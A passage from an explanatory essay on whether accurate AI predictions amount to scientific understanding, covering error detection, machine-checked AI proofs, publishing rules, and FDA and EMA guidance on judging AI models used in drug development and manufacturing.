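A preference for simplicity may not lead to the right mechanism either. An ellipse describes the orbit of one undisturbed planet at least as simply as a force law does. The force law is the simpler description only when the data include systems that ellipses describe badly, such as three stars orbiting one another. And if two mechanisms fit all the data equally well, writing one into the model doesn't make it the true one, by McCormick's argument about hidden causes.

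Building in the right assumptions also requires knowing them. Liu and colleagues got a network to calculate forces by showing it only a planet's latest two positions, a restriction they could choose because they knew Newton's laws. By contrast, the researchers who built BPNet extracted a new rule about protein binding from a trained network and confirmed it by editing DNA in living cells. Explanations of trained models can therefore lead to discoveries about the world, provided that someone tests them outside the model.

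### Is a perfect predictor enough?

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI tools could lead researchers to believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. Researchers might also think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those the tools can test, or treat a tool as objective when it reflects the views of the people who made it. If a whole field uses similar tools, few people may be able to notice these mistakes. The warning draws on research into how people overestimate their own understanding, not on measurements of scientists before and after they adopted AI. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading language models proposed similar hypotheses, which is consistent with the warning but does not show that scientists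 who used the models were misled.

Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that even an oracle whose predictions were always correct would not be doing science. They hold that fundamental science aims at understanding, which requires a person who can say why something happens and what would have happened under different conditions. By this standard, AlphaFold leaves scientific work to be done, because it predicts a protein's folded shape without showing how the protein folds. They want developers to judge scientific AI by five norms: whether people can trace its claims to evidence, whether it is consistent with itself and with established knowledge, whether others can check its outputs, whether its stated uncertainty is accurate, and whether scientists can reason with its results.

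How much work an oracle would leave for scientists depends on which questions it could answer. Astronomers would learn little about gravity from one that predicted only undisturbed orbits. If it also correctly predicted what would happen after the Sun's mass doubled or a second star arrived, they could vary one condition at a time and work out the law from its answers. The understanding would still be the astronomers' own, as Thais and colleagues insist, but nearly all the evidence would have come from the oracle.

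Sullivan co-wrote the paper, which is slightly surprising because its first norm rejects accurate predictions from opaque processes. Sullivan's position and the norm are compatible if the chain of evidence can run outside the model, through experiments that test its outputs. The paper also uses the example of Google DeepMind's GNoME, which predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Materials scientists criticised many of them as impractical to make or of little use. A fully transparent model that looked only for stable crystals would have had the same problem, so this example concerns something other than understanding.

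### How errors come to light

The amount of explanation scientists need depends largely on what would happen if the model were wrong:

| Use | What reveals an error | What may stay hidden | Useful evidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening molecules before a laboratory test | The molecule fails the test | Good molecules that the model rejected | More successes than a deprived baseline, including on unfamiliar chemistry |
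| Daily weather forecasting | The next day's weather | Failures in rare conditions | Tests on extreme and altered conditions |
| A diagnosis that doctors act on at once | A later test or the course of the illness, if anything | Errors that treatment conceals | Tests at new hospitals and on altered images |
| A causal claim in a paper | Another experiment, perhaps years later | A rival mechanism that fits the same data | An intervention on the system itself |

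Checking a model's predictions often is the best substitute for knowing why it is right, but this works only for common errors. If a forecasting model fails badly on one day in a thousand, a year of daily checks has about a 69% chance of including no such day. In medicine, some errors never come to light, because a healthy person who receives unnecessary treatment and stays well looks like a successful case.

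People who approve a model's outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern in them. The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents. Each rating seemed plausible by itself, and the quality staff approved them all. When Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings, they noticed that the tool always rated one site's incidents medium or low. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". This site did packaging, and some of its incidents should have been rated high.

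Using a model to support a causal claim differs from the other uses because the reason is part of the claim. A weather forecast made for the wrong reason can still be correct, but a claim that one gene controls another is wrong if both merely respond to a third gene, however well the model predicts their activity.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a result can be certain even if nobody knows how its author arrived at it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two similar calculations on a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the table's determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with *n* rows, each is a sum of *n*! terms, but a well-known method finds the determinant in roughly *n*³ steps.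 The proofs established that no comparably quick method exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, whether the AI found it by insight, trial and error or imitating an old paper. Readers therefore don't need to trust the AI, but they still need to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend.

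A claim about cells or storms needs evidence from the cells or storms themselves, so a program can't check it the way it would check a proof. Unlike a proof, which covers every case in its statement, an experiment covers only the cases tested.

People still want to understand results even when they are certain of them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The conference listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions, so the committee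 also had a practical reason to discourage careless ones. A video is a limited test of understanding, since an author can rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), some theorists want a stronger test for academic jobs and have urged hiring committees to check how well candidates understand their own recent papers.

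Rules elsewhere in publishing have focused on responsibility and disclosure. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because a model can't take responsibility for the work, and that researchers should document their use of one. Authors who are responsible for their work can still be careless, and Thais and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than 100 fabricated references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025. REFORMS, a checklist that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 for research that uses machine learning, addresses shortcuts more directly. Researchers who follow it explain why each input is legitimate for the task and describe where they don't expect their findings to hold. None of these rules requires evidence that a model follows the mechanism found in nature.

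### What drug regulators ask for

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out the agency's approach to models used as evidence about drugs. The draft drew on more than 500 submissions involving AI between 2016 and 2023. Under this approach, a company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it, then assesses the risk. It plans suitable checks, carries them out and documents the results. The company or the FDA then decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

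The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being observed for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model uses images of vials to check whether they contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could also be serious, but staff separately measure a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence and makes the risk medium.

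The FDA mentions only in a footnote that some methods of assessing risk also consider how easily people would detect the harm. Ease of detection matters in the second example. If 1% of the vials in a large batch were underfilled and the model missed them, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 82% of the time. Whether sampling makes the model much safer therefore depends on the sample's size and how common the errors are.

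For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for details of its inputs, design and training, and for tests on independent data, such as data from a different trial or health-care system. It warns that models can learn features that are peculiar to a group of patients and have little to do with anatomy or disease. Tests in a different health-care system could reveal some of these shortcuts. But the FDA does not ask for evidence that the model follows nature's mechanism. If the evidence for a model is too weak, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model. The draft excludes drug discovery, which is consistent with Duede's argument, since a drug must pass the same trials whatever suggested it.

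The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar approach. Its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) treats AI in drug discovery as potentially low-impact if poor performance would harm only the developer. But before a model can affect the main result of a late-stage trial, the company should test it on newly collected data from a setting like the one where it will be used. The company must also freeze the model before anyone learns which patients received the drug. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *European Regulator Clarifies Guidance on the Use of AI* (2024), the EMA accepts that nobody can fully explain some models, but may then expect human oversight and openness about what happens when the model performs badly. *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), a list of ten principles the two agencies published together,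 tells developers to consider interpretability and explainability along with predictive performance, but sets no minimum for either.

The EMA's reflection paper is final, but the FDA's guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The journalist Kelly Bilodeau reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the pace of its AI plans uncertain. Eglovitch reports in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026) that the FDA's drug centre updated its plans for the year in July to include guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical studies.

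A European draft on drug manufacturing, *Annex 22*, comes closest to requiring that a model be right for the right reasons. The European Commission wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates. For models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, manufacturers would have to record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, using attribution methods such as SHAP or heat maps where applicable. Reviewers would check that these features were "relevant and appropriate" before approving the test results. The EMA (2026) said in February that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected a final text by the end of the year. The text was still a draft in early November. Its ban on generative AI in critical work may change, since the EMA held a workshop in the summer to reconsider it, as GMP Publishing's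 *Annex 22* explains.

Even this draft covers only what the model uses, not whether the resulting rule is correct about nature. The experiments with planted hospital tags and the impossibility theorems also showed that heat maps and SHAP are weak evidence of what a model uses. A manufacturer could learn more by changing a suspect feature, such as the lighting in the vial images, and recording whether the model's decisions change.
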